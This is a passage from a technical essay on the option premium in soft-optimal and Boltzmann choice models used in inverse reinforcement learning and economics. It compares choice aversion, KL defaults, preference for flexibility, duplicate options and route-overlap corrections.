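- The other expects to quit soon. Staying is then worth only about 0.52, so they quit 37% of the time, again as they expected.

In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) gave what they believed was the first published example of this kind, with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98. For a range of β values, repeatedly applying the Boltzmann operator could lead to either of two solutions. When they ran a standard learning algorithm with a Boltzmann policy at β = 16.55, its estimates moved back and forth between the two without converging.

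With ordinary discounting, the hard and soft equations each have exactly one solution, because neither the maximum nor the log-sum-exp can enlarge a difference between two sets of Q-values. The Boltzmann operator can enlarge a difference, because raising the higher Q-value raises the average both directly and by making the demonstrator choose the better action more often. An observer who uses the noise-aware model may therefore have to specify a solution before calculating a likelihood.

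Asadi and Littman's remedy was to replace the Boltzmann operator with one they call mellowmax:

(1/ω) log[(1/n) Σ exp(ωQ(a))]

Mellowmax takes the log of the average exponential instead of the log of the sum. With ω = β, it equals the choice-averse value with κ = 1. The mellowmax agent isn't quite a choice-averse demonstrator, though, because its β is set in each state to make the average value of its choices equal the mellowmax value, so its noisiness varies from state to state. According to *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018), some ω always makes the mellowmax value equal to the Boltzmann average for a given set of Q-values. No single ω does this for every set, so the two models remain different.

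### A price on the size of the menu

Fudenberg and Strzalecki introduced κ because they thought the standard model favoured large menus too strongly. Limited attention, errors in carrying out a decision and the effort of deciding might all make someone dislike at least some additions to a menu. They say they themselves would sometimes prefer a menu with one great choice to the same menu with several awful choices added.

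For n equally good options worth q, their value is

V = q + (1 − κ)(log n)/β

so κ scales the premium down and, above 1, turns it into a penalty. (They fix β at 1; dividing the penalty by β extends their formula to other temperatures.) The same factor applies over a long horizon. The accumulated premium of about 139 in the region with four actions per state falls to about 69 at κ = 0.5 and to zero at κ = 1, and at κ = 2 it becomes a loss of 139.

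When options differ in value, κ sets a standard that a new option has to meet. Suppose the demonstrator would choose the new option with probability p. Adding it raises the log-sum-exp by −log(1 − p) and raises the penalty by κ log((n + 1)/n), where n is the number of options already there. The demonstrator welcomes the new option if

p > 1 − (n/(n + 1))^κ

The table illustrates this at β = 1. The third column gives the value a new option must exceed if the only existing option is worth 0.

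| κ | Minimum p, one existing option | Minimum worth beside an option worth 0 | Minimum p, nine existing options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none | 0% |
| 0.5 | 29% | −0.88 | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.10 | 19% |

At κ = 0, the demonstrator values every added option. Between 0 and 1, they accept options that are somewhat worse than what they have, but not very poor ones. At κ = 1, they want a new option only if they would choose it more often than someone picking at random from the enlarged menu. Above 1, a new option has to be clearly better, and adding an exact match for their only existing option leaves them worse off.

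Merging two menus that have no options in common also shows the difference. At κ = 0, the merged menu is better than either original. At κ = 1, its value lies between theirs. For κ between 0 and 1, it can't be worse than the worse menu, but it may beat both. For κ above 1, it can't beat the better menu and may be worse than both.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki give three equivalent forms of the model, one with random shocks, one with entropy and one with Luce's weights. The entropy form gives κ a psychological meaning. The demonstrator maximizes the average value chosen plus (at β = 1)

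(1 − κ)H(p) − κR(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the choice and R(p) = log n − H(p) is its distance from an even choice. The first term represents a liking for randomness. The second treats an even choice as free and any departure from it as costly, as if the demonstrator had to pay attention to favour one option over another. At κ = 0 only the first motive is present, at κ = 1 only the second, and in between they mix. But the form with random shocks gives the same behaviour, so a fitted κ doesn't show that attention is the reason.

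**Work or college.** For the student who chooses between work and college, with everything equally good as before, the probability of going to college becomes

2^(γ(1 − κ)) / (1 + 2^(γ(1 − κ)))

Without discounting, the student chooses college 67% of the time at κ = 0, 59% at κ = 0.5, 50% at κ = 1 and 33% at κ = 2. At κ = 2, the student usually avoids college, and only because it would leave them with a decision to make.

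Now suppose that one of the two jobs after college is worth 2 less than the other jobs, and β = 1. The student would take it 12% of the time. The option premium makes up for these mistakes if κ is small, and the student is indifferent between work and college at

κ = −log(1 − 0.12)/log 2 ≈ 0.18

Fudenberg and Strzalecki derive the same formula for someone choosing between subscribing to a magazine and deciding on each issue as it comes out, ignoring any difference in price. The probability of skipping an issue replaces 0.12. A reader who would skip 30% of issues subscribes more than half the time if κ is above 0.51. A reader who would skip more issues must dislike choosing more to subscribe that often.

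κ also affects whether people would rather decide early or late, and transport researchers have applied the same penalty to the junctions of a road network.

No single κ makes the choice-averse model match the noise-aware model. Matching the noise-aware value of 0 for {0, 0} requires κ = 1, but matching −0.24 for {0, −2} requires a κ of about 0.53. The models disagree even about how to rank menus of the same size. A choice-averse demonstrator prefers {0, −2} to {0, −10} whatever their κ, because the penalty κ log 2 is the same for both. A noise-aware demonstrator prefers {0, −10}, because they would almost never choose the option worth −10 but would sometimes choose the one worth −2.

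Hopeless options also affect the two demonstrators differently. If a state has one good exit, adding a door that leads off a cliff barely lowers the state's value for a noise-aware demonstrator. At κ = 1 and β = 1, it lowers the value for a choice-averse demonstrator by almost 0.69, because an even choice would take the door half the time and the demonstrator is penalized for avoiding it.

This penalty applies at every step. In the stay-or-quit example, a demonstrator with κ = 1 would incur a penalty of nearly 0.69 per step to be sure of staying, but the reward for staying is only 0.2. They quit 39% of the time and value the state at 0.24, although a perfect chooser would get 10 from it. Setting κ = 1 removes the bonus for having equally good options, but it can heavily penalize any sustained, deliberate course of action. Whether that is realistic depends on whether people have to make a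 fresh effort at each step.

### Staying close to a default

At κ = 1, the demonstrator pays for departing from an even choice. A natural generalization is to let them pay for departing from some other default policy μ, such as a habit. They then choose the distribution p that maximizes

Σ p(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/μ(a))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, work out the solution. The demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to μ(a) exp(βQ(a)), and the value of the state is

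V = (1/β) log Σ μ(a) exp(βQ(a))

Since the default probabilities add up to 1, the sum is now a weighted average of the exponentials. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the value can't exceed that of the best action, which removes the option premium. If all the options are equally good, the state is worth as much as any one of them, whatever the default. A uniform default has μ(a) = 1/n, which gives the choice-averse value with κ = 1.

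Schulman and colleagues remark that an even default has the same effect as the usual entropy bonus "up to a constant". That constant is (log n)/β at every choice, where n is the number of available actions. If n is the same in every state and the task never ends, the constant adds the same amount to every state's value and doesn't affect behaviour. If n differs between states, the added amount also differs, and it is exactly the premium for equally good options. The constant can also affect behaviour if the demonstrator can end the task. In the example of staying or quitting, the soft-optimal demonstrator values the state at about 10 because it receives a bonus for facing another choice. Without that bonus, the value would be 0.24.

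Levine (2018) also drops this constant in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, which treats choosing actions as inferring which actions someone took, given that they acted well. He first gives each of the |A| actions the same prior probability, 1/|A|, which produces an average over actions. He then leaves out the prior and writes the soft value with a plain integral. This is harmless in his setting, where every state has the same set of actions. But applying the final formula to a street network, where junctions differ in the number of roads leading out, adds a preference for junctions with more exits that the original average didn't contain.

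When the default isn't even, the value of a menu depends on the demonstrator's habits. Take the menu {0, −2} at β = 1. A demonstrator who takes the better option 90% of the time by default values the menu at −0.09. If that default is only 10%, the demonstrator values the menu at −1.51 and ends up taking the better option 45% of the time. An observer who assumed the plain Boltzmann rule would then conclude that the option worth −2 was slightly better.

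Levine points out that a modeller can always move the default into the reward. Adding (1/β) log μ(a) to the reward for each action and then using the ordinary soft equations gives the same behaviour. A choice-averse demonstrator with κ = 1 therefore behaves exactly like a soft-optimal demonstrator whose reward is reduced by (log n)/β whenever they choose from n options. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used the same method, in a setting with no rewards, to remove their agent's preference for rooms with many actions.

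### Branches that belong to chance

A state can also have many continuations because the world is unpredictable. Suppose a crowd in the square carries the walker onto one of the three routes across at random. There are still three routes, but the walker no longer chooses among them. Should the walker still prefer the square?

The causal entropy model counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices. The crowd's randomness adds nothing to the square's value, so at β = 1 the square is worth −1, the same as the corridor. If a modeller uses the entropy of the whole path instead, the crowd's randomness counts as much as the walker's own, and the square is worth −1 + log 3, or 0.10, as if the walker had chosen the route.

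The maximum entropy method of 2008 goes wrong in a subtler way when the world is random. Ziebart and colleagues approximated the probability of a path by multiplying the exponential of its reward by the probability that chance would allow it. Levine shows what this weighting does to the Bellman equation. With β written in, the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))]

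where the ordinary soft equation has E[V(s′)]. The crowd now adds nothing to the value of the square, because its three outcomes are equally good and the average of three equal exponentials is the same exponential. The method gives no credit for the number of random outcomes, but it gives too much credit for lucky ones.

Consider an action that leads to 0 or −2 with equal probability. Its expected value is −1, but at β = 1 the formula gives −0.57. This equals the choice-averse value of the menu {0, −2} at κ = 1 because the formula treats the world's probabilities as a default policy that the demonstrator can depart from at a penalty. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the agent implicitly assumes that it can influence the dynamics. In this example, the model behaves as if the good outcome had an 88% probability.

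The error can be very large when a good outcome is unlikely. At β = 1, a ticket with a 1% chance of winning 10 has an expected value of 0.10, but the formula gives 5.40. Levine describes the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking, since one very good outcome can dominate the sum even if much worse outcomes are more likely. Allowing only distributions over paths in which the world follows its true probabilities corrects the error. The demonstrator can then change only their own actions, which restores the ordinary soft Bellman equation.

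Some people are optimistic about chance, and Chan and colleagues include this among the biases they model. Their optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescales. The 2008 weighting tilts probabilities in the same way, but without a separate parameter ω. With ω separate from β, a modeller can describe someone who makes few mistakes but expects too much luck, or someone who makes many mistakes but judges the odds correctly. In the 2008 weighting, β controls both mistakes and optimism, so an observer who lowers β to allow for more mistakes also models the demonstrator as less optimistic.

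## Whether the premium is a preference for flexibility

A soft-optimal demonstrator values every added option. People often do too, because they don't yet know what they will want. If the option premium describes this motive, the soft model captures something about people that the hard-value and noise-aware models miss. Otherwise, it assumes a preference that demonstrators may not have.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who pick a menu now and an item from it later. Suppose a diner is booking a table for next Friday. One restaurant serves only fish, another only meat, and a third serves both. The diner is equally likely to want fish or meat that day, and the dish they want will be worth 1 and the other 0. Either specialist restaurant is worth 0.5 on average, while the third is worth 1. A diner who already knew which dish they would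 want could get the same 1 from the specialist that serves it.

In general, if the diner will have taste s with probability p(s), a menu A is worth

V(A) = Σ p(s) × (the highest u(a, s) among the options a in A)

where u(a, s) is what option a is worth to someone with taste s.

The argument that the option premium is a preference of this kind goes as follows:

1. Someone unsure of their future tastes gains from a larger menu.
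2. The shocks in Rust's model are such tastes, because the demonstrator doesn't know them in advance but sees them before choosing.
3. A menu is therefore worth the expected value of its best option, and for independent Gumbel shocks this is the log-sum-exp.
4. So the premium measures a real gain from being able to choose later.

The mathematics is sound, since a full set of shocks can serve as s in the formula. But a demonstrator's noise may not have the properties the argument needs.

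### What a liking for menus reveals

The converse of Kreps's theorem also holds. If someone never ranks a menu below a part of it, and a further condition is met, they choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. However, Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that any utility function for such preferences also fits a person who is extremely pessimistic about their future tastes. The soft value never falls when a menu grows, so it fits both descriptions.

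Kreps's model also left the set of possible future tastes undetermined. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) identified that set by giving the person a richer set of options to choose from. Its model also lets the person prefer commitment in some contingencies, as a dieter might prefer a menu without dessert. A preference for larger menus therefore doesn't show that uncertainty about one's tastes is the reason for it, although such uncertainty is a good reason to prefer them.

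### Tastes or errors

A demonstrator with the menu {0, −2} and β = 1 takes the option worth −2 12% of the time. If the shocks are tastes, that option is the better one on those occasions, and the demonstrator gets 0.13 on average. If the shocks are errors, the demonstrator makes the same choices but gets −0.24 on average. The difference of 0.37 is the whole option premium, which the demonstrator receives if the shocks are tastes but which exists only in the formula if they are errors.

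It is hard for a modeller to call the shocks errors and keep the log-sum-exp. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) point out in *Dynamic Random Utility* that this interpretation fits badly with a demonstrator who counts future shocks as part of a menu's value. Someone who expected to make errors would count them as losses, as the noise-aware demonstrator does.

β also means something different in each reading. A second equally good option adds 6.93 to a state's value at β = 0.1 and only 0.07 at β = 10. This makes sense if a low β means that tastes vary a lot, because someone with changeable tastes gains more from having a choice. But if a low β means carelessness, the premium is largest for the demonstrator who is worst at picking the right option.

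The taste reading has trouble with very bad options. Gumbel shocks have no upper limit, so every option is sometimes the best. Suppose the walker can stay on the path or take a door that leads off a cliff, and the door's value is 10 lower. At β = 1, the model predicts that they take the door about once in 22,000 visits. An observer would surely call that an error, but the soft value treats the door as the walker's best option on that visit and counts having it as a benefit.

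### Who is uncertain

Kreps's argument requires the demonstrator to be uncertain about their own future tastes. The noise in a fitted model measures what the observer can't predict, which may be quite different from the demonstrator's own uncertainty.

A large group of walkers can behave exactly as the soft model predicts even if none of them values flexibility. Each walker might have known for years which of the four routes to the shop they like best. If their tastes for the routes are independent draws from the same distribution, each route is the favourite of a quarter of the group, and three-quarters of the group cross the square. Yet each walker would be no worse off if every route but their favourite were closed.

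Fudenberg and Strzalecki rule this case out by assuming, as most empirical work does, that the demonstrator knows no more about future shocks than the analyst does. They say they assume this to keep the model tractable. Frick and colleagues allow tastes to persist, so they expect someone who voted Republican in 2016 to be more likely than a Democratic voter to choose the Republicans in 2020. An observer who ignores such persistence treats settled differences between people as if each person were still undecided.

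The shocks must also be separate for each option. If the same rain falls on all three routes across the square, no route is better than the others, so having three doesn't help.

### Shocks to actions and shocks to outcomes

Even real, independent tastes produce the wrong kind of liking for options if the model attaches them to the wrong thing. Frick and colleagues illustrate this with someone who can consume a today, or wait and choose between a and b tomorrow. Suppose a is this year's phone and b is the next model. One way to model changing tastes is to give each phone a shock on the day the person gets it:

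- Buy now: v(a) + shock for a today
- Wait: γ × E[the higher of v(a) + shock for a tomorrow and v(b) + shock for b tomorrow]

Most models that economists fit to data, including the soft-optimal one, add another shock to the second line for waiting itself. The act of waiting doesn't give the person a phone, so this shock is unrelated to either phone or to what the person will get tomorrow.

Researchers had a practical reason for putting an independent shock on every action. Fudenberg and Strzalecki give the example of a shopper who chooses what size of tuna can to buy and eats the tuna later. If shocks affect only the eating, and the shopper knows them all from the start, the model predicts the purchase with certainty, which no real data would fit. If the shopper learns about the shocks gradually, the model can produce varied purchases, but it generally has no convenient formula. With an independent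 shock on every action, the model produces varied purchases and has a convenient formula.

What the model implies about flexibility depends on whether the shocks apply to outcomes or to actions. In their slides for *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick and colleagues compare a menu with one option to a menu that adds a second. If only outcomes have shocks, a rational person always takes the larger menu, except when there is a tie. If actions have independent shocks, the person sometimes takes the smaller menu, but less than half the time. For example, Fudenberg and Strzalecki's student, who finds everything equally good, rejects college and its choice of two jobs a third of the time when there is no discounting.

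More variable tastes can even make the person choose flexibility less often. Suppose one menu contains only an option worth 0, the other also contains an option worth 1, and there is no discounting. The table shows what a soft-optimal demonstrator does.

| β | Value of the larger menu | Probability of taking the smaller menu |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.31 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 27% |

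When tastes become more variable, the larger menu becomes more valuable, as Kreps's reasoning would predict. But the shocks to the choice between menus grow faster than that value does, so the demonstrator picks the smaller menu more often.

The placement of the shocks also affects estimates of patience. The shock for waiting adds noise to the decision whether to buy the phone now, so a model with this shock needs a bigger difference in value between the two actions to explain the same split between buyers and waiters. Frick and colleagues prove that, if the shocks have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, such a model gives a lower estimate of the discount factor than the outcome-shock model when most people buy now, and a higher one when most people wait.

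### Deciding early or late

The clearest way to tell the option premium from an ordinary preference for flexibility is to let the demonstrator choose when to decide. In the slides' example, a student has offers from Harvard and MIT and can accept one before or after the visit days. The course starts at the same time either way. A student who wants to keep their options open waits, because they may learn something from the visits. If the visits are uninformative, they lose nothing by waiting.

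Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that a soft-optimal demonstrator who discounts the future prefers to decide early. Suppose the two courses are equally good and worth 0, β = 1, γ = 0.9, and the course starts one period after the early deadline. Deciding early gives the student a premium of log 2 now, while deciding late gives the same premium one period later, so it is worth 0.9 × log 2 now. The next table adds choice-averse students, for whom κ sets the penalty on menu size, and a student who will discover on the visits that one course is worth 1 to them and the other −1.

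| Student | Decide before the visits | Decide after the visits |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal (κ = 0) | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Choice-averse, κ = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice-averse, κ = 2 | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Learns their taste on the visits | 0 | 0.90 |

The soft-optimal student wants to decide sooner, as if deciding were pleasant, while the student with κ = 2 puts it off as if it were unpleasant. Only the student in the last row waits because of what they might learn.

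The proof for options of unequal value is short. Let x = exp(v) for each option, and let k be the number of periods between the early and late dates. At β = 1, leaving out terms that both plans share, the two plans are worth

early: log Σ x^(γ^k)

late: log (Σ x)^(γ^k)

The early plan raises each x to a power and then adds the results, while the late plan adds the x's first and then raises the total to the same power. With discounting, the power is between 0 and 1, so the early plan always gives more. For example, if the x's are 9 and 16 and the power is a half, the early plan gives 3 + 4 = 7 and the late plan gives √25 = 5. At κ = 1, averages replace the sums and the inequality reverses. In the same example, the early plan gives (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 and the late plan gives √12.5, or about 3.54. A student with κ = 1 therefore prefers to wait unless the options are equally good.

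A soft-optimal student will even accept a slightly worse result in order to decide early. Suppose one course is worth 1 and the other is still worth 0. The student picks the better course 73% of the time when deciding late, but 71% when deciding early, because discounting shrinks the difference between the courses but not the noise. Deciding early lowers the discounted value of the course they end up with by 0.02 but raises the premium by 0.08, so they prefer to decide early. They switch to deciding late once κ exceeds about 0.85.

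The preference for the early deadline is stronger when the course starts further in the future. Choosing between the two deadlines one period earlier, the student with equally good courses picks the early one only 52% of the time. This figure rises towards 65% as the start of the course is moved later, because the late premium shrinks towards zero while the early one stays at log 2. The effect also doesn't depend on the Gumbel distribution. Frick and colleagues show that a discounting agent with any independent, identically distributed shocks to actions decides early more than half the time, and that larger shocks strengthen this tendency. This is because the shock arrives when the agent decides, even if the consequences come much later.

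The test has two limits. First, a soft-optimal demonstrator has no preference about timing without discounting, so most route-choice models don't wrongly predict a preference for deciding early, but they still fail to predict that someone who expects to learn something strictly prefers to wait. Second, people may want to decide early for reasons other than an option premium. Fudenberg and Strzalecki mention people who decide early so that they don't have to remember to do it later, which their model doesn't cover, and people who want to get a decision over with, which they say fits a κ below 1. They knew of no evidence on how common it is to prefer early or late decisions, or on how these preferences relate to liking large or small menus.

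### Deriving the premium from axioms

Pitis defends the premium without relying on taste shocks. He starts from a conflict with expected-utility theory, whose independence axiom implies that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. By that rule, the menu {0, −2} is worth −0.24 at β = 1, whereas its soft value is 0.13.

Pitis resolves the conflict by applying the independence axiom only to chance. He defines a base prospect as a plan that fixes every action in advance, so that any remaining randomness comes from the world. Expected-utility theory governs lotteries over these plans. Together with a requirement of consistency over time, it gives the usual relation Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], which Pitis assumes also holds when the agent still has choices to make in s′. This leaves open what such a state is worth. Four conditions settle it when there are at least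 three actions:

- **Policy IIA:** The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values.
- **Policy monotonicity:** The agent takes better actions more often.
- **Value monotonicity:** Improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.
- **Value IIA:** The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.

The two policy conditions imply the Boltzmann rule. The odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so when differences in Q-value add, the odds must multiply, and only an exponential function has this property.

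To get the value of the menu, let f(p) be the value lost by removing an action that the agent takes with probability p. A menu of two actions has the same value whichever action one starts from:

Q₁ + f(π₂) = Q₂ + f(π₁)

Under the Boltzmann rule, Q₁ − Q₂ = (1/β) log(π₁/π₂), which fixes the difference between f(π₁) and f(π₂). Many functions satisfy this condition. With three actions, the total must also be the same whichever order the second and third are added to the first. Only f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p) satisfies both conditions. Adding actions to a menu one at a time with this formula gives the log-sum-exp, and the soft Bellman equation follows.

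Value IIA is a strong condition. At β = 1, it requires an action that the agent takes 30% of the time to add 0.36 to the value of its menu, whether the menu has two actions or fifty. Pitis acknowledges that his proof relies heavily on this condition, and the rival demonstrators show the extent of that reliance.

Hard-value demonstrators who choose by the Boltzmann rule satisfy the other three conditions but fail Value IIA. Removing the worse option from {0, −2} or {0, −4} does not change the menu's value to them, although they choose that option 12% of the time in the first menu and 2% in the second. Noise-aware demonstrators and choice-averse demonstrators with κ = 1 also fail Value IIA. For them, a menu of two or three equally good options keeps its value when one is removed, although they choose each option half the time from two and a third of the time from three.

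Pitis shows that, given his other assumptions, the two value conditions, including Value IIA, can be replaced with the rule that a small improvement to an action raises the menu's value by π times as much, where π is the probability that the demonstrator takes the action. This is expected if the shocks are tastes, because the demonstrator benefits from the improvement when they take the action. Frick and colleagues cite a general theorem from econometrics to this effect. The rule has no such justification for a demonstrator who makes errors, because the improvement also changes how often they err. The rule therefore gives no independent reason to accept Value IIA, since the axiom already assumes the link between choosing and benefiting that the taste reading was supposed to establish.

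Pitis argues that choice is valuable because an agent who is the source of its randomness can still deviate, while an agent facing an imposed lottery can't. This is a reason to value a choice at least as much as a lottery with the same outcomes, but it doesn't justify a premium of exactly H(π)/β. If the agent will learn nothing new before it acts, the ability to deviate may be worth nothing. Pitis concedes that his axioms "do not explain why choice itself is valuable", and that he takes this value as a premise.

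### A preference, a design decision or a by-product

Pitis describes the choice between the soft and hard Bellman equations as a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose. For an artificial agent this seems right. An agent built to maximize reward plus entropy does prefer states with more options, because entropy is part of its objective. Pitis also mentions a practical benefit of IIA: engineers can add or remove actions without recalibrating the odds between the others. That benefit comes from the Boltzmann rule, though, and a hard-value agent has it too.

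An observer doesn't design the person who demonstrates a task, so whether that person values having options is a question of fact. Pitis states that his axioms constrain what an agent should do, whereas Luce was trying to describe what people do. His theorem therefore can't establish whether a particular demonstrator has this preference.

The claim that the premium is a real preference is strongest when tastes vary from day to day and the demonstrator likes or dislikes the action itself. For Harold Zurcher, for example, an unoccupied service bay makes it cheaper to replace an engine today, so the shock affects the action and its cost. The walk to the shop also supports the claim fairly well, since a dry arcade is pleasant to walk through. The claim is much weaker for students choosing when to accept an offer, because accepting brings them nothing they will enjoy until the course begins.

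A demonstrator may like having options but dislike choosing among them. In *The Price of Flexibility*, Ortoleva (2008) imagines a customer who prefers a phone company with six calling plans to one with either three or forty. He models the value of a menu as the expected value of its best option minus a penalty for the effort of deciding which option to pick. To separate the two parts, he considers lotteries over menus in which the person has to choose from every menu before learning which one counts. The soft value has no term for the effort of choosing, so an observer who fits it can only see the net effect of the two motives.

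For human demonstrators in general, the evidence favours treating the premium as a by-product of a convenient noise term, though it sometimes resembles a real preference. Economists added an independent shock to each action because this made their models tractable. The demonstrator in these models sometimes rejects a menu that contains every option in the alternative plus others, and wants to decide before the information arrives. Someone with Kreps's motive for flexibility would do neither. Frick and colleagues allow that such a model may suit consumers who aren't fully rational, but question whether it suits profit-maximizing firms.

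An observer who thinks a demonstrator values flexibility can model that preference without a log-sum-exp. Suppose each of the four routes to the shop is independently crowded half the time, which adds a minute, and the walker sees the crowds only on reaching the corridor or the square. If the crowds are part of the state, the hard value of the corridor is −1.5 on average. The square's is −1.125, because crossing it takes an extra minute only when all three ways across are crowded, which happens one time in eight. The difference of 0.375 is the average number of minutes saved by choosing the square, and it can't exceed half a minute however many ways across there are. The soft model at β = 1 gives the square an advantage of 1.10 even without crowds, and that advantage grows without limit as more ways across are added.

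## Duplicate and overlapping continuations

The square has a premium of (log 3)/β because the modeller counted three ways across it. The corridor might be ten floor tiles wide on a more detailed plan. If the modeller lists a walk along each row of tiles as a separate action, the corridor has ten onward actions worth −1 each. At β = 1, its soft value rises from −1 to −1 + log 10, or 1.30, while the square's stays at 0.10. The probability that the walker takes the corridor in the soft model rises from 25% to 77%, although neither the building nor the walker has changed.

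Splitting a state's only action into ten identical ones adds (log 10)/β to the state's soft value. The gain is smaller if the state has other actions. Splitting an action that the demonstrator takes with probability π into m copies adds

(1/β) log(1 + (m − 1)π)

so at β = 1, replacing an action taken half the time with ten copies adds 1.70. The gain recurs at every step. If the modeller splits every action into ten throughout a region, its value rises by 230 at β = 1 and γ = 0.99.

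In Kreps's account of preference for flexibility, duplicate options add no value. His diner picks the best dish for whatever taste they turn out to have, so a menu that lists the same fish ten times is worth no more than one that lists it once.

### Red buses, blue buses and paraphrases

Pitis traces the problem to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1960. In the best-known version, a commuter likes driving and taking a red bus equally and does each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. With three equally good options, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the commuter drives only a third of the time. IIA forces this result because the odds between the car and the red bus must stay at one to one regardless of the other options. At β = 1, the soft value of the commuter's menu also rises by log(3/2), or about 0.41, even though the commuter is no better off.

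Pitis gives a newer example, in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies. Ten are paraphrases of each other and one has a different meaning. The Boltzmann rule gives the paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the distinct reply 9%. If the modeller lists two meanings instead of eleven replies, each gets 50%, and the soft value at β = 1 falls from 2.40 to 0.69.

Copies on the current menu affect all four demonstrators compared earlier, because they all choose from it by the Boltzmann rule. Copies on tomorrow's menu affect them differently, and only the hard-value demonstrator ignores those copies completely. A noise-aware demonstrator gains nothing from copies if all the options are equally good. On the menu {0, −2}, though, a second copy of the poor option makes the demonstrator more likely to choose poorly and lowers the menu's value from −0.24 to −0.43 at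 β = 1, while a copy of the good option raises it.

### Finer grids and continuous actions

When actions vary continuously, someone has to decide how finely to divide them. Suppose a modeller places a grid with spacing h over a range of actions. The number of grid points is proportional to 1/h, so for a fine grid

V ≈ (1/β) log ∫ exp(βQ(a)) da + (1/β) log(1/h)

Halving the grid spacing adds (log 2)/β to the value, which grows without limit as the grid gets finer. Each dimension of the action contributes separately, so halving the spacing for all seven joints of a robot arm adds 4.85 at β = 1. Like the (log n)/β premium for equally good options, this term affects behaviour if it differs between states or if the task can end.

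A grid over space causes more trouble, because it also sets the number of steps. In a hall of 10×10 cells, each a metre wide, with β = 1 and a walking cost of 2 per metre, each step costs 2. This is above the threshold of 1.34 that keeps the sum over paths finite. If the modeller halves the width of the cells and keeps the same cost per metre, each step costs 1, which is below the new threshold of 1.38, so the sum diverges.

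Many formulas for continuous actions drop the log(1/h) term and keep only the integral. The answer then depends on which variable describes the action. Suppose a person can walk at any speed from 1 to 2 metres per second and likes all speeds equally. Integrating over speed gives a probability of 1/2 that the person walks faster than 1.5 metres per second, but integrating over seconds per metre, from 0.5 to 1, gives a probability of only 1/3.

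A default policy makes this assumption explicit. If the copies of an action share the original's default probability, splitting the action changes nothing. If the default is spread evenly over the listed actions, the copies again get extra probability. Pitis notes that the usual way of training language models on human preferences penalizes departures from a reference policy. With equal values, the eleven replies then keep their reference probabilities, so the paraphrases get 91% in total only if the reference policy already gave them that much.

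A robot arm can move in too many ways to list, so programs compare a demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested how much the sample matters. Twelve people guided an arm carrying a coffee mug, and in one task they had to keep it away from a laptop. The researchers inferred preferences from each demonstration ten times, using a different sample each time. In the laptop task, with samples of 100 movements or fewer, the standard Boltzmann model gave less consistent answers than a model that accounts for similarity between movements. With 300 or 1,000 movements, the researchers found no significant difference.

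### Two routes that start together

A modeller can delete exact copies, but many continuations overlap only partly. Suppose the arcade closes, leaving the walker with three two-minute routes to the shop. The corridor route doesn't overlap with the others. The routes to the left and right of the fountain share their first minute, from the door to the edge of the square.

The soft model gives each route a probability of 1/3. The hard-value model gives the corridor 1/2 and the other routes 1/4 each, because it splits the probability evenly at the door and again at the fountain.

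Ziebart and colleagues used a network of this shape to argue against the hard-value model. In that model, a route competes only with the alternatives at each fork, not directly with routes that branched off earlier. Researchers in sequence labelling call this label bias. Ziebart and colleagues objected that the model gives routes with equal rewards different probabilities, and that the best route may not be the most probable. For example, if the corridor route took 2.3 minutes, a hard-value walker with β = 1 would take it 43% of the time and each of the faster routes 29% of the time.

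The hard-value model's split also depends on the direction of travel. On the way home, all three routes leave the shop separately, so it gives each of them 1/3. The soft model gives each route 1/3 in both directions.

Ziebart and colleagues also compared the models on 7,403 taxi trips held out of the training data. The soft model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance that drivers drove, compared with 77.3% for the hard-value model. The soft model also gave the actual routes a higher average log-probability, −6.85 against −7.91. Some of that advantage may come from restricting the sum to reasonably good paths, and the comparison doesn't isolate how drivers split between overlapping routes.

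Transport researchers object to the soft model's answer instead. According to *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, which follows a 1999 discussion by Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, equal thirds are unrealistic for such a network, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are more sensible. The criticism also applies to the 2008 maximum entropy model, which is equivalent to the recursive logit. As *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* explains, routes that share streets probably also share features that the modeller hasn't recorded, such as noise during the first minute to the square, which would affect both routes across it.

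### How much of the route is shared

Equal thirds are right if each complete route has its own independent attractions. The other split is right if the two routes beside the fountain are effectively one option, or if the walker makes one noisy choice at the door and another at the fountain, and the second choice brings no benefit that could affect the first.

Neither model takes account of how long the routes stay together. Suppose instead that every metre of ground has a small independent, normally distributed shock, and that the walker knows all the shocks before leaving. If the two routes share a fraction s of their length, their total shocks have a correlation of s, and the corridor is the best route with probability

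1/4 + arcsin((1 + s)/2)/(2π)

This gives 33% if the routes don't overlap, 38% if they share half their length, 46% if they share 95% of it, and 50% only if they are the same route. For a walker with tastes of this kind, the true probability is therefore usually between the two models' predictions, and it is the same in both directions.

### Path size

One kind of correction reduces the weight of a route that overlaps with others. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) describes the path size logit as arguably the most commonly used route choice model. It sets

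P(route) ∝ (path size)^b × exp(β × reward of the route)

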